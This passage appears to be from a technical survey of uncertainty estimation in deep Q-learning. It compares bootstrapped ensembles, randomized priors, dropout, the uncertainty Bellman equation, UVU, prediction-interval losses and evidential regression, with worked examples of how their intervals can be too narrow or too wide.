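Networks with the same initial weights and the same training data would give identical estimates. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first widely used way to make them differ in deep reinforcement learning. The method, bootstrapped DQN, is named after the bootstrap, a statistical method that repeats an estimate on random resamples of the data. The network has ten output branches, or heads, on top of shared image-processing layers. Each head starts from its own random weights, and flags stored with each transition determine which heads may train on it. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random, then takes the actions that head estimates to be most valuable until the episode ends.

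The share of data that each head receives controls the width of the interval. Suppose the heads estimate the mean of $n$ rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, and each head sees each reward with probability $p$. The variance between heads is then approximately

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $p = 0.5$ this equals $\sigma^2/n$, the correct squared standard error. With $p = 0.9$ the interval is a third of the correct width, and with $p = 1$ it has zero width. According to Chen and colleagues, the original Atari experiments used $p = 1$, so the heads differed only in their initial weights. Osband, Blundell and colleagues found this initial diversity sufficient for exploration in their experiments, but cautioned that it would not always be enough. They suspect that the diversity lasts because each head also has its own target network, so small initial differences can grow as the heads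 fit different labels.

Different initial weights and resampling capture different kinds of uncertainty. Heads with different initial weights extrapolate differently to unfamiliar observations. But if they all fit the same hundred coin tosses, they all arrive at the same average, so the spread between them doesn't reflect the error in that average. Resampling the tosses for each head produces a spread that does reflect this error, provided the data vary. After a single toss, every head that trains on it outputs the same value and the interval collapses, as it does with learned quantiles. Similarly, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that if an agent has never received a reward, all its labels are consistent with a value of zero, and a bootstrapped ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited.

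Sharing layers keeps the running time to about 20% more than DQN's on one machine, but makes the heads more alike. The main evidence for their usefulness is a test of exploration. In a chain of $N$ states, the agent has to keep moving right to reach the large reward at the end. An agent that doesn't plan its exploration over several steps needs at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average, which is over half a million for $N = 30$. Among the DQN variants tested, only bootstrapped DQN succeeded on long chains, and a version that switched heads at every step failed. On Atari, the 2016 agent reached human-level scores about 30% sooner than DQN, but its peak scores were similar. Neither test measured the coverage of intervals built from the heads.

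### Randomized prior functions

To keep the heads apart where there are no data, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer add a second network to each member of the ensemble. It has random weights and never trains. The member's estimate is the sum

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a)$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network and $p_k$ the fixed one, called a randomized prior function. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the labels, so the members agree where data are plentiful. Far from the data nothing makes $f_k$ cancel $p_k$, and the members continue to differ.

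For linear models with normally distributed noise, the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The simplest case has one unknown number with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance $\lambda$, and $n$ measurements $y_i$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Each member draws a value $\tilde{\theta}_k$ from the prior, adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every measurement to get $\tilde{y}_{ik}$, and fits its trainable part with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\lambda$ times that part's square. The sum of its fixed and trained parts is

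$$\frac{\sum_i \tilde{y}_{ik} + (\sigma^2/\lambda)\,\tilde{\theta}_k}{n + \sigma^2/\lambda}$$

Its variance across members is $\sigma^2/(n + \sigma^2/\lambda)$, which is the posterior variance. With $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$, the standard deviation is 1 before any data arrive, which is the width of the prior, and falls to 0.5 after three measurements and 0.1 after 99. The members also still disagree after a single measurement, unlike in the plain bootstrap.

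The proof does not extend to deep networks, where the method resamples transitions with probability 0.5 instead of adding noise, and the designer chooses the scale of the prior networks. Tripling that scale would roughly triple the interval's width in states far from the data, even though the agent has learned nothing new about them. A larger scale doesn't always help exploration either. In the experiments in van der Vaart's (2026) dissertation, *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raising the scale from the default of 5 to 15 or 30 still did not lead to a good policy on a pole-balancing task.

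### Dropout and fixed masks

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the network makes predictions. Running the same input through the network ten times gives ten estimates, and their spread serves as the measure of uncertainty. Only one network needs training, and each estimate requires one additional pass through it.

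This spread is flawed as an uncertainty estimate because it need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that duplicating the entire dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The training loss is an average over the data, so duplicates do not change which weights minimise it, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. For example, suppose a network sums the weights of 100 units, each switched on with probability one half, and is trained on an action whose reward is always 1. The squared error is lowest when every weight is 1/50.5. The output then has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10, whether the network is trained on one observation or a million. Here the width depends on the number of units and the dropout rate. Other researchers have adjusted the dropout rate to the data, which improves the approximation in the limit but with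 no guarantee of how fast. Osband, Blundell and colleagues could not get useful uncertainty estimates from dropout on a noisy regression task where bootstrapped networks gave reasonable ones.

Masksembles, a technique from computer vision, replaces the random selections with a small, fixed set of masks. Each mask defines a sub-network, and the designer controls how much they overlap. Singh, Ittoo and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents for Noisy Environments*, apply this to a DQN with four masks and call the result MASURE. They use the variance $\sigma^2(s,a)$ between sub-networks to shrink the learning step:

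$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{Q}(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\sigma^2(s,a)}\,\big(y - \hat{Q}(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $y$ the Bellman target and $\hat{Q}$ the mean of the sub-networks. A standard deviation of 1 halves the step, and a standard deviation of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The rule has no parameter to tune, but it depends on the units of reward, because multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

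The masks save more memory than computation. The table shows the memory and computation used on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. SunriseDQN is an earlier method, run here with five separate networks.

| Method | Parameters | Operations per prediction | Operations per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 9,860 | 24,640 |
| SunriseDQN | 24,980 | 49,280 | 123,200 |
| MASURE | 6,020 | 36,690 | 91,720 |

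MASURE uses about a quarter less computation than SunriseDQN, but it produces four estimates instead of five, so the computation per estimate is nearly the same.

Singh and colleagues trained agents on three control tasks and, after 100 clean episodes, added occasional 500-step bursts of strong noise to the observations. Over eight random seeds, MASURE collected more reward than the other methods on LunarLander and CartPole. On MountainCar, where rewards are rare, bootstrapped DQN did best. The states that matter there are unexplored and therefore uncertain, so MASURE's smaller steps slow learning about them. In a second test, the agents predicted which of more than 250,000 insurance policies customers would cancel. MASURE's balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 64.3% ± 1.8, against 63.8% ± 0.9 for bootstrapped DQN and 63.5% ± 1.2 for DQN. These ranges overlap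 almost entirely. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the masks and how much from the smaller steps, or whether the variance rose during the bursts.

### How doubt about later states passes back

An action value includes the rewards of later states, so an interval around it should include the doubt about those states as well. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a rule for carrying this doubt backwards. Like the value distribution of Luis and colleagues, it starts from a posterior over possible environments. Under a fixed policy $\pi$, each draw from that posterior has mean rewards $\hat{\mu}$, transition probabilities $\hat{P}$ and action values that satisfy

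$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{\mu}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \hat{P}(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,\hat{Q}(s',a')$$

Suppose first that the transition probabilities are known and that beliefs about the rewards of different states are independent. The variance of $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is then the variance of $\hat{\mu}(s,a)$ plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the sum. The sum is a weighted average, and the variance of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the variances. This gives

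$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat{Q}(s,a) \le \mathrm{Var}\,\hat{\mu}(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,\mathrm{Var}\,\hat{Q}(s',a')$$

Unknown transition probabilities contribute another local term, which is at most

$$Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat{P}(s'|s,a)}{\mathbb{E}\,\hat{P}(s'|s,a)}$$

where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of an action value. Writing $\nu$ for the two local terms together, $\bar{P}$ for the posterior mean of the transition probabilities and replacing the inequality with an equality gives the uncertainty Bellman equation:

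$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \bar{P}(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,u(s',a')$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the solution $u$ of the uncertainty Bellman equation is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the action value. The proof assumes that mean rewards are bounded and that the agent never returns to the same state within an episode.

A three-step chain shows why the equation uses variances. Each step leads to the next with certainty, the local variance is 1 everywhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The last step has only its local variance of 1. The step before it has variance $1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.81$, and the first has $1 + 0.81 \times 1.81 = 2.47$. Some exploration methods instead add standard deviations, by giving a bonus proportional to the local standard deviation at each step.

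| Step | Variance | Standard deviation | Standard deviations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (last) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.81 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| First | 2.47 | 1.57 | 2.71 |

A 90% interval for the first step should have a half-width of 2.58, but adding standard deviations gives 4.46 because it treats independent errors as perfectly correlated. The gap grows with the horizon. For an infinite chain at $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct standard deviation is 7.1, while the sum of standard deviations is 100.

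In an experiment by O'Donoghue and colleagues, an agent chose between an action with a single reward and one that started a chain of ten smaller rewards. When both actions had been tried equally often, their values were equally uncertain, but the summed bonus for the chain was $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times too large. An agent that used the summed bonus took much longer, on average over 500 runs, than one that used the uncertainty Bellman equation to discover that the single reward was better.

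These figures assume that the errors at the three steps of the chain are independent. If one unknown quantity set the mean reward at all three steps, the errors would have the same sign and 2.71 would be correct. The uncertainty Bellman equation would then give too narrow an interval.

To apply the equation to a DQN, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave the network a second output that learns $u$. The local uncertainty comes from the features $\phi(s)$ that the last layer receives:

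$$\nu(s,a) \propto \phi(s)^{\top}\,(\Phi_a^{\top}\Phi_a)^{-1}\,\phi(s)$$

The rows of $\Phi_a$ are the features of all past states in which the agent took action $a$. If each state has its own feature, the expression equals one divided by the number of visits. The method slowed DQN by only about 10%, and in 2018 it raised the median Atari score from 79% to as much as 126% of human level. But it ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. The features disregard irrelevant changes, such as a new background, and the paper presents this as an advantage, but an unfamiliar image that produces familiar features also gets a narrow interval. Atari games also violate the theorem's assumptions, as the authors acknowledge.

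### Shared and independent targets

An ensemble can carry doubt backwards without a separate equation if each member trains on its own targets:

$$y_k = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

When each member computes its own target, disagreement about the next state carries over into the labels for the current state. With a shared target, such as one computed from the ensemble's mean, every member gets the same label and this disagreement is lost. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer give the example of a state that always leads, with no reward, to a state whose value is uncertain. Separate targets pass back $\gamma$ times the disagreement about the second state, while a shared target passes back none. Bootstrapped DQN uses separate targets. MASURE uses the mean of its sub-networks, so its variance leaves out most of the uncertainty about later rewards.

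Separate targets raise the question of whether the spread settles down, since each refresh of the target networks changes the distribution of the labels. Van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, describe the process as an operator on distributions. It draws a complete set of action values from the current distribution, applies the Bellman equation to them and adds independent noise that stands for local uncertainty. They prove that each application shrinks the Wasserstein distance between any two distributions by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the process converges to the same distribution from any start. For a fixed policy and noise with mean zero, the mean of that distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. If the Bellman equation multiplies the vector of action values by a matrix $A$, and the noise has covariance $\Sigma_\epsilon$, the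 limiting covariance $\Sigma_Q$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_Q = A\,\Sigma_Q A^{\top} + \Sigma_\epsilon$$

The operator can converge to the wrong width. Suppose a single state always leads back to itself, and its mean reward is uncertain with standard deviation 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the value is ten times the mean reward, so its standard deviation should be 10. The operator adds fresh noise each time, as if every visit had a different unknown mean reward, so its standard deviation converges to $1/\sqrt{1-0.81} = 2.29$. Ensemble members that keep the same resampled data throughout get this case right, because each member's value is ten times its own estimate of the mean reward.

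| How the estimates get their targets | Standard deviation, three-step chain | Standard deviation, single looping state |
|---|---|---|
| Own target, same resampled data throughout | 1.57 | 10 |
| Own target, fresh noise at each update | 1.57 | 2.29 |
| Shared mean target | 1 | 1 |

The limiting distribution also shows how the values of different actions are related. In an example with one state and two actions, van der Vaart and colleagues find that the values are strongly correlated because both actions lead to the same future. The intervals for the two values can be wide and overlap even when it is fairly clear which action is better, so comparing separate intervals for each action can overstate the uncertainty about which to choose.

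Separate targets do not remove the bias caused by taking the maximum. Van der Vaart shows that the mean of the distribution is too high when each sampled set of values is used both to choose the best next action and to evaluate it. In a test environment with 30 states and 5 actions, the overestimation grew in proportion to the local noise. It disappeared when one sample was used to choose the action and an independent sample to evaluate it, as in Double DQN.

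### One network in place of an ensemble

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, obtain this backward flow of doubt without training an ensemble. Their method, UVU, uses a fixed network $g$ with random weights and a trainable network $u$. It generates an artificial reward for each transition in the data:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy of interest would take next. Rearranged, this says that $g(s,a) = r_g + \gamma g(s',a')$, so $g$ is exactly the value function for these rewards. Network $u$ learns from them by ordinary Bellman updates. If the data cover everything the policy would do, $u$ ends up equal to $g$. The squared difference $(u-g)^2$ at any state and action is the measure of uncertainty.

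If the policy takes actions that are not in the data, the difference between $u$ and $g$ remains at those actions, and updates carry it back to earlier states. Suppose the policy takes an untried action in the third state of a chain, where $u - g = d$. The update for the second state sets $u$ to $r_g$ plus $\gamma$ times the value of $u$ in the third state. This equals the second state's $g$ plus $\gamma d$, so the error there is $\gamma d$. The same update makes the first state's error $\gamma^2 d$.

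Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-networks with different initial weights. A UVU model with $M$ output heads gives the same distribution of variance estimates as $M + 1$ separately trained networks. The variance in these formulas depends on which transitions are in the data but not on the rewards observed. For the coin toss that ends the episode, the width would be zero whether the data held one toss or ten thousand. UVU therefore measures uncertainty due to missing transitions but not the uncertainty due to noisy rewards, which resampling can capture.

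The experiments used a grid world where the agent must open a door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that was expert at some combinations of task and layout but always failed at others, such as doors on the north wall. Each agent could reject some tasks at the start and received one of the rest, so it scored well if its uncertainty was highest for the tasks it could not learn from the data. The table gives average returns for three grid sizes. The ensembles are bootstrapped DQNs with randomized priors. Random network distillation is an older method that trains a network to copy a fixed random one and uses its error to measure how unfamiliar the current input is.

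| Method | Size 5 | Size 8 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, rejecting tasks at random | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 at sizes 5 and 10, where their 90% confidence intervals overlap, and scored slightly higher at size 8, with much less computation. Random network distillation did worse than rejecting tasks at random. Most starting situations were in the data, so their familiarity didn't show whether later situations would be missing from it. The ensemble of three was too small. Design also matters, since Zanger (2026) reports in the dissertation *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that small ensembles of deliberately different designs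 explored better than larger uniform ones.

The task required only a correct ranking of uncertainties. Intervals that were all ten times too narrow would produce the same rejections, so these scores do not show that the intervals achieve their nominal coverage.

### The effect of priors and assumed noise

Bayesian versions of DQN try to sample the network's weights from a posterior, which combines a prior over the weights with a likelihood. The likelihood is an assumption about how the labels scatter around the estimates. Most versions use normal distributions for both, mainly for convenience. *Priors Matter* (2025), also a chapter of van der Vaart's dissertation, tests whether these assumptions suit deep Q-learning.

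The first evidence of a problem is the cold posterior effect, already known from supervised learning, in which narrowing the posterior improves performance. Raising the posterior density to the power $1/T$, with a "temperature" $T$ below 1, makes it narrower. For a normal posterior, $T = 0.1$ cuts the standard deviation to about a third, and at $T = 0$ only the best-fitting weights remain. If the prior and likelihood were right, $T = 1$ should do best. Van der Vaart compared $T = 1$, $0.1$ and $0$ on four simplified Atari games, with 50 random seeds each, and agents earned more reward at lower temperatures. This held even on the game for which he had tuned the settings at $T = 1$, and on Deep Sea, a test of exploration where understating uncertainty should do harm.

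The prior is part of the cause. In Q-networks trained on 18 tasks, the weights of a hidden layer had more extreme values than would be expected under a normal distribution, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted them much better. Switching to a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation raised the returns at $T = 1$. A prior fitted to the weights of networks trained on other tasks raised them further and almost closed the gap to $T = 0$ in three of the four games. Neither prior made much difference at $T = 0$.

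Statistical tests also rejected the assumed normal distribution of the errors between estimates and targets in every environment, and the logistic distribution that some researchers prefer did no better. The shape of the errors varied between tasks and changed during training. When the agent instead used a likelihood fitted to a trained agent's errors, $T = 1$ outperformed $T = 0$ in three games, but returns were far lower than with the normal likelihood. In the fourth game, the agent learned nothing. Van der Vaart attributes this to the sharp peak of the fitted distribution, which makes the training loss hard to minimise.

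How well the algorithm samples from the posterior may also matter. In work outside reinforcement learning, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish the influence of sampling from that of the prior. If the prior causes the cold posterior effect, changing the prior should alter the effect under every sampling method.

All the comparisons in deep Q-learning measured reward, so they do not show that the narrower posteriors had better coverage. Coverage also depends on the assumed noise, which affects the width of the intervals. In the coin example, the half-width of the confidence interval is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. A Bayesian DQN needs a value for the corresponding noise in its targets before it has seen any targets. Van der Vaart used 0.56 for the Atari-style games and 0.1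 for Deep Sea, because these values gave good returns. With plentiful data and all else equal, the first setting makes the intervals 5.6 times as wide as the second.

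## Networks trained to output the bounds or the evidence directly

The methods described so far obtain a width by comparing several estimates, such as quantiles, heads or sub-networks. Researchers in supervised regression have also trained single networks to estimate uncertainty directly. Some output a lower and an upper bound, while evidential networks output the parameters of a distribution, from which short formulas give the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Both kinds need only one forward pass. But they learn their widths from labels, and a DQN's labels are computed partly from its own estimates.

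### Losses for a lower and an upper bound

Lower-upper bound estimation (LUBE), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011, gives a network two outputs, a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$. Its loss combines the mean width $W$ of the intervals in a batch with their coverage $\hat{p}$, the share of labels that they contain:

$$\frac{W}{R}\left(1 + e^{\lambda \max(0,\; p - \hat{p})}\right)$$

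Here $p$ is the target coverage, $R$ the range of the labels and $\lambda$ a weight. Because the coverage term multiplies the width, a network that sets every width to zero gets a loss of zero, however many labels it misses. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, found that networks occasionally did this. Their quality-driven loss adds the two terms instead:

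$$W_{\text{capt}} + \lambda\,\frac{n}{p(1-p)}\,\max(0,\; p-\hat{p})^2$$

$W_{\text{capt}}$ is the mean width of only the intervals that capture their labels, so it does not penalize the width of an interval that misses. The coverage penalty comes from a likelihood. If each of the $n$ labels in a batch falls inside its interval with probability $p$, the number captured is binomial, and for large $n$ it is approximately normal with variance $np(1-p)$. The negative logarithm of that normal density gives the squared term, which applies only when coverage is below the target. Pearce and colleagues suggest batches of more than about 50 for this approximation, while the original DQN used 32.

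Suppose the network cannot distinguish ten observations, so it gives them all the same interval, and their labels are 3.2, 3.5, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.9. For $p = 0.9$, the factor $n/(p(1-p))$ is 111. An interval from 3.2 to 4.8 captures eight of the ten labels, so its penalty is $111 \times (0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 1.11$ times $\lambda$.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Loss at $\lambda = 1$ | Loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
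|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3.2, 5.2] | 90% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| [3.2, 4.8] | 80% | 1.6 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| [3.2, 4.4] | 70% | 1.2 | 5.64 | 1.64 |
| [3.5, 4.4] | 60% | 0.9 | 10.90 | 1.90 |

For a stated coverage of 90%, the interval that minimizes the loss has 90% coverage when $\lambda = 1$ but only 70% coverage when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the loss in this form. A small movement of a bound usually leaves the number of captured labels unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is usually zero and the width term keeps shrinking the interval. Pearce and colleagues therefore use a smooth count in the penalty. Each label contributes the product of two sigmoids, $\sigma(s(y-L))$ and $\sigma(s(U-y))$, with $s = 160$ for labels scaled to unit variance. A label 0.01 inside a bound then counts as 0.83 of a capture. A label 0.2 outside has practically no influence. This matters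 little when labels are fixed, but in a DQN, a refresh of the target network could move all the labels out of an interval, and the loss would do little to move the interval back towards them.

On ten regression datasets, 95% intervals from ensembles of five such networks averaged 11.6% narrower than those from ensembles that assume normal noise. Coverage ranged from 92% to 98%, and training took two to ten times as many passes through the data. A single network estimates only the scatter of the labels, so an ensemble was necessary. Pearce and colleagues describe a one-weight network that learns an upper bound of 0.9 from data at the input 1.0. At the input 2.0, where it had no training data, it outputs 1.8 "with little basis". To account for this uncertainty, they place the final upper bound 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the ensemble's upper bounds, and the final lower bound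 1.96 standard deviations below the mean of its lower bounds.

A DQN also needs a point estimate to rank its actions, and the middle of an interval is a poor one. If an action returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, the shortest 90% interval is [0, 10]. Its midpoint is 5 but the action value is 4, so an agent that used midpoints would prefer this action to one that always returns 4.5. *PIVEN* (Simhayev, Katz and Rokach, 2020) adds a third output $v$ between 0 and 1 to the bounds $L$ and $U$, and predicts $vU + (1-v)L$. In this example, $v = 0.4$ gives the correct value of 4. The training loss adds an ordinary regression loss on this prediction to a variant of the quality-driven loss, so the network can also learn from labels that fall outside their intervals.

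Skewed labels affect the choice of bounds too. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles is [0.05, 3.00], while [0, 2.30] has the same 90% coverage and is 22% narrower. In *Tube Loss*, Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) generalise the pinball loss to two bounds at once and include a parameter that shifts the interval towards the region where labels are densest. They prove that coverage approaches the stated level as data accumulate, assuming independent examples from one fixed distribution.

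### Coverage of a Bellman target

A programmer can use any of these losses with Bellman targets as labels. Training could then show 90% coverage, but this would be the share of the network's own targets that fall inside its intervals.

The delayed coin toss is the worst case, because the labels for the earlier action all end up at 0. Setting both bounds to 0 then captures every label and brings the quality-driven loss to zero, its minimum. But the return is never 0, so the interval contains none of the returns.

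The failure is less complete but still severe when there is noise at every step. If each reward has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a 90% interval for the target contains only about 18% of the returns. A constant error in the target network shifts the labels and the bounds together, so the intervals fit the returns even less well but the measured coverage doesn't change.

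Refreshing the target network can temporarily reduce even the coverage of the targets. If a refresh shifts the labels by one standard deviation, an interval that covered 90% of the old labels covers 74% of the new ones until training adjusts the bounds.

Passing each bound back separately instead makes the interval too wide. Suppose the lower bound $L$ is trained to output the 5% quantile of $r + \gamma L(s',a')$ and the upper bound $U$ the 95% quantile of $r + \gamma U(s',a')$. In the example with independent noise, the half-width settles at $1.645\sigma/(1-\gamma) = 164.5\sigma$, about 14 times the correct $11.7\sigma$. This happens because the lower bound is computed as if every future reward were unusually low, and the upper bound as if every one were unusually high.

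A sound version would need labels that are actual returns, or samples from an accurate return distribution, and the policy would have to stay fixed while the agent collected them. In one experiment, Gan and colleagues settled on a policy and then estimated its return distribution from simulated runs. Each label takes many steps to collect, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward keeps more than 1% of its weight for about 460 steps. Returns from neighbouring steps also share most of their rewards, so a long episode supplies far fewer independent labels than it has steps. Coverage would have to be checked on episodes not used in training. The interval width would still need an extra term for uncertainty from limited data, such as the spread of bounds across an ensemble.

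### Evidential regression

Evidential regression aims to provide that additional term without an ensemble. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that a label $y$ is normally distributed with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For each input, the network outputs a distribution over these two unknowns, called the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution:

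$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_0,\ \sigma^2/\nu\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

It has four parameters. The first, $\mu_0$, is the best guess of the mean, and $\nu$ can be read as the number of imaginary observations behind that guess. The shape $\alpha$ and scale $\beta$ describe the belief about the noise variance. Three formulas turn them into a prediction and its uncertainty:

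$$\text{prediction} = \mu_0, \qquad \text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The aleatoric variance is the expected value of $\sigma^2$, and the epistemic variance is the variance of $\mu$.

For example, when $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 8$, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1, which equals the variance of the mean of four independent observations that each have variance 4.

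The training data contain labels but not $\mu$ or $\sigma^2$. Averaging over both unknowns gives the label a Student-t distribution centred on $\mu_0$, with $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and squared scale $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the observed label plus a penalty, $\lambda\,|y-\mu_0|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, which discourages the network from outputting strong evidence where its prediction is wrong.

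Amini and colleagues trained a network on a noisy cubic curve for inputs between −4 and 4, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range. On nine regression datasets, the method matched or beat dropout and ensembles on the likelihood of test labels, and ran about three to four times as fast as either did with five samples.

### Why the loss does not identify the epistemic part

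The likelihood depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. Different pairs with the same value of this expression fit the labels equally well but imply different epistemic variances. In every row of the table, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu = 10$.

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
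| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |

For a given $\alpha$, the labels determine the sum of the two variances but not how that sum splits between them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points this out and shows that the penalty does not produce a sensible split. Whenever some error remains, the penalty falls as $\nu$ shrinks, so the loss is lowest when $\nu$ goes to zero and nearly all the variance counts as epistemic, however much data there is.

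In practice training stops long before that. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on the cubic curve and found that $\nu$ falls fastest where the prediction errors are large, mostly in the first passes through the data. It falls more slowly as the errors shrink. The final value therefore reflects how quickly the network fitted each region, which often correlates with how much data the region had. The noise in their data had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, yet the aleatoric output peaked at about 0.7. In a DQN, $\nu$ is an even weaker proxy for the amount of data, because each refresh of the target network can create new errors in states that the agent has visited thousands of times.

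Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove a related result for classification. The losses they study average an ordinary loss over the network's distribution of possible predictions. If the ordinary loss is convex, the average prediction never has a higher loss than the spread-out distribution, so training favours complete certainty. Designers add a penalty for concentrated distributions to counter this, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues computed the best distribution over a fair coin's probability of heads. The table gives its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 9.97 for complete ignorance.

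| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

An entropy of 4.9 can mean a thousand tosses or a hundred thousand, depending on a number that the designer chose.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extends the criticism to a broad class of regression, classification and count models. It compares their evidential distributions with the spread of predictions from retraining an ordinary network on fresh datasets of the same size. In a simulation with 100 such datasets, the evidential distributions were far from this spread at every penalty weight tried. According to its analysis, the penalty fixes a total budget of uncertainty for the training points, regardless of how much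 the data warrant. The paper also cites *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) for the result that existing losses of this type, including those for regression, do not reward a faithful representation of epistemic uncertainty.

### Replies and repairs

The main defence of evidential networks is that many uses need only a ranking of uncertainties. Meinert and colleagues grant that the method remains valuable when high uncertainty is used only to refer a decision to a person, since the exact value then matters little. Jürgens and colleagues likewise suggest that relative scores explain why the method detects out-of-distribution inputs well. Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, go further and interpret evidential networks as out-of-distribution detectors, whose epistemic output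 does not vanish even with infinite data.

This defence is weaker where noise varies between inputs, as it does between states in most environments. Large errors lower $\nu$ whether they come from ignorance or from noise. Meinert and colleagues tested this on a curve with a narrow spike in the middle and noise whose standard deviation was ten times as large on the right side. Under the original loss, some of the extra noise was counted as epistemic uncertainty, which distorted even the ranking. Dividing each error by the predicted width in the penalty largely corrected this. They also propose $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as the epistemic measure, but it was less helpful than the original formula for estimating depth from photographs, and they acknowledge that they cannot fix the underlying problem.

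*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) proposes another repair. Where the predicted uncertainty is very high, the gradient vanishes and the network cannot learn from the samples there, so the method adds a term that restores the gradient. This helps the network fit the labels but does not supply the missing information about how to divide the variance. Shen and Wornell recommend adding uncertainty about the model itself, which does supply relevant information but requires the extra computation that evidential methods were meant to avoid.

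Evidential outputs have nevertheless spread in reinforcement learning. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses them for state values and replaces the error penalty with a prior over the four parameters. Such a prior can select one row of the first table above, but the choice then reflects the prior. *SEVI* (2026) trains an evidential network to predict the probability of a safety violation, using labels from a slowly updated copy of the network. Its epistemic output therefore describes evidence about those labels, which can be consistent but wrong.

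### CEQR-DQN

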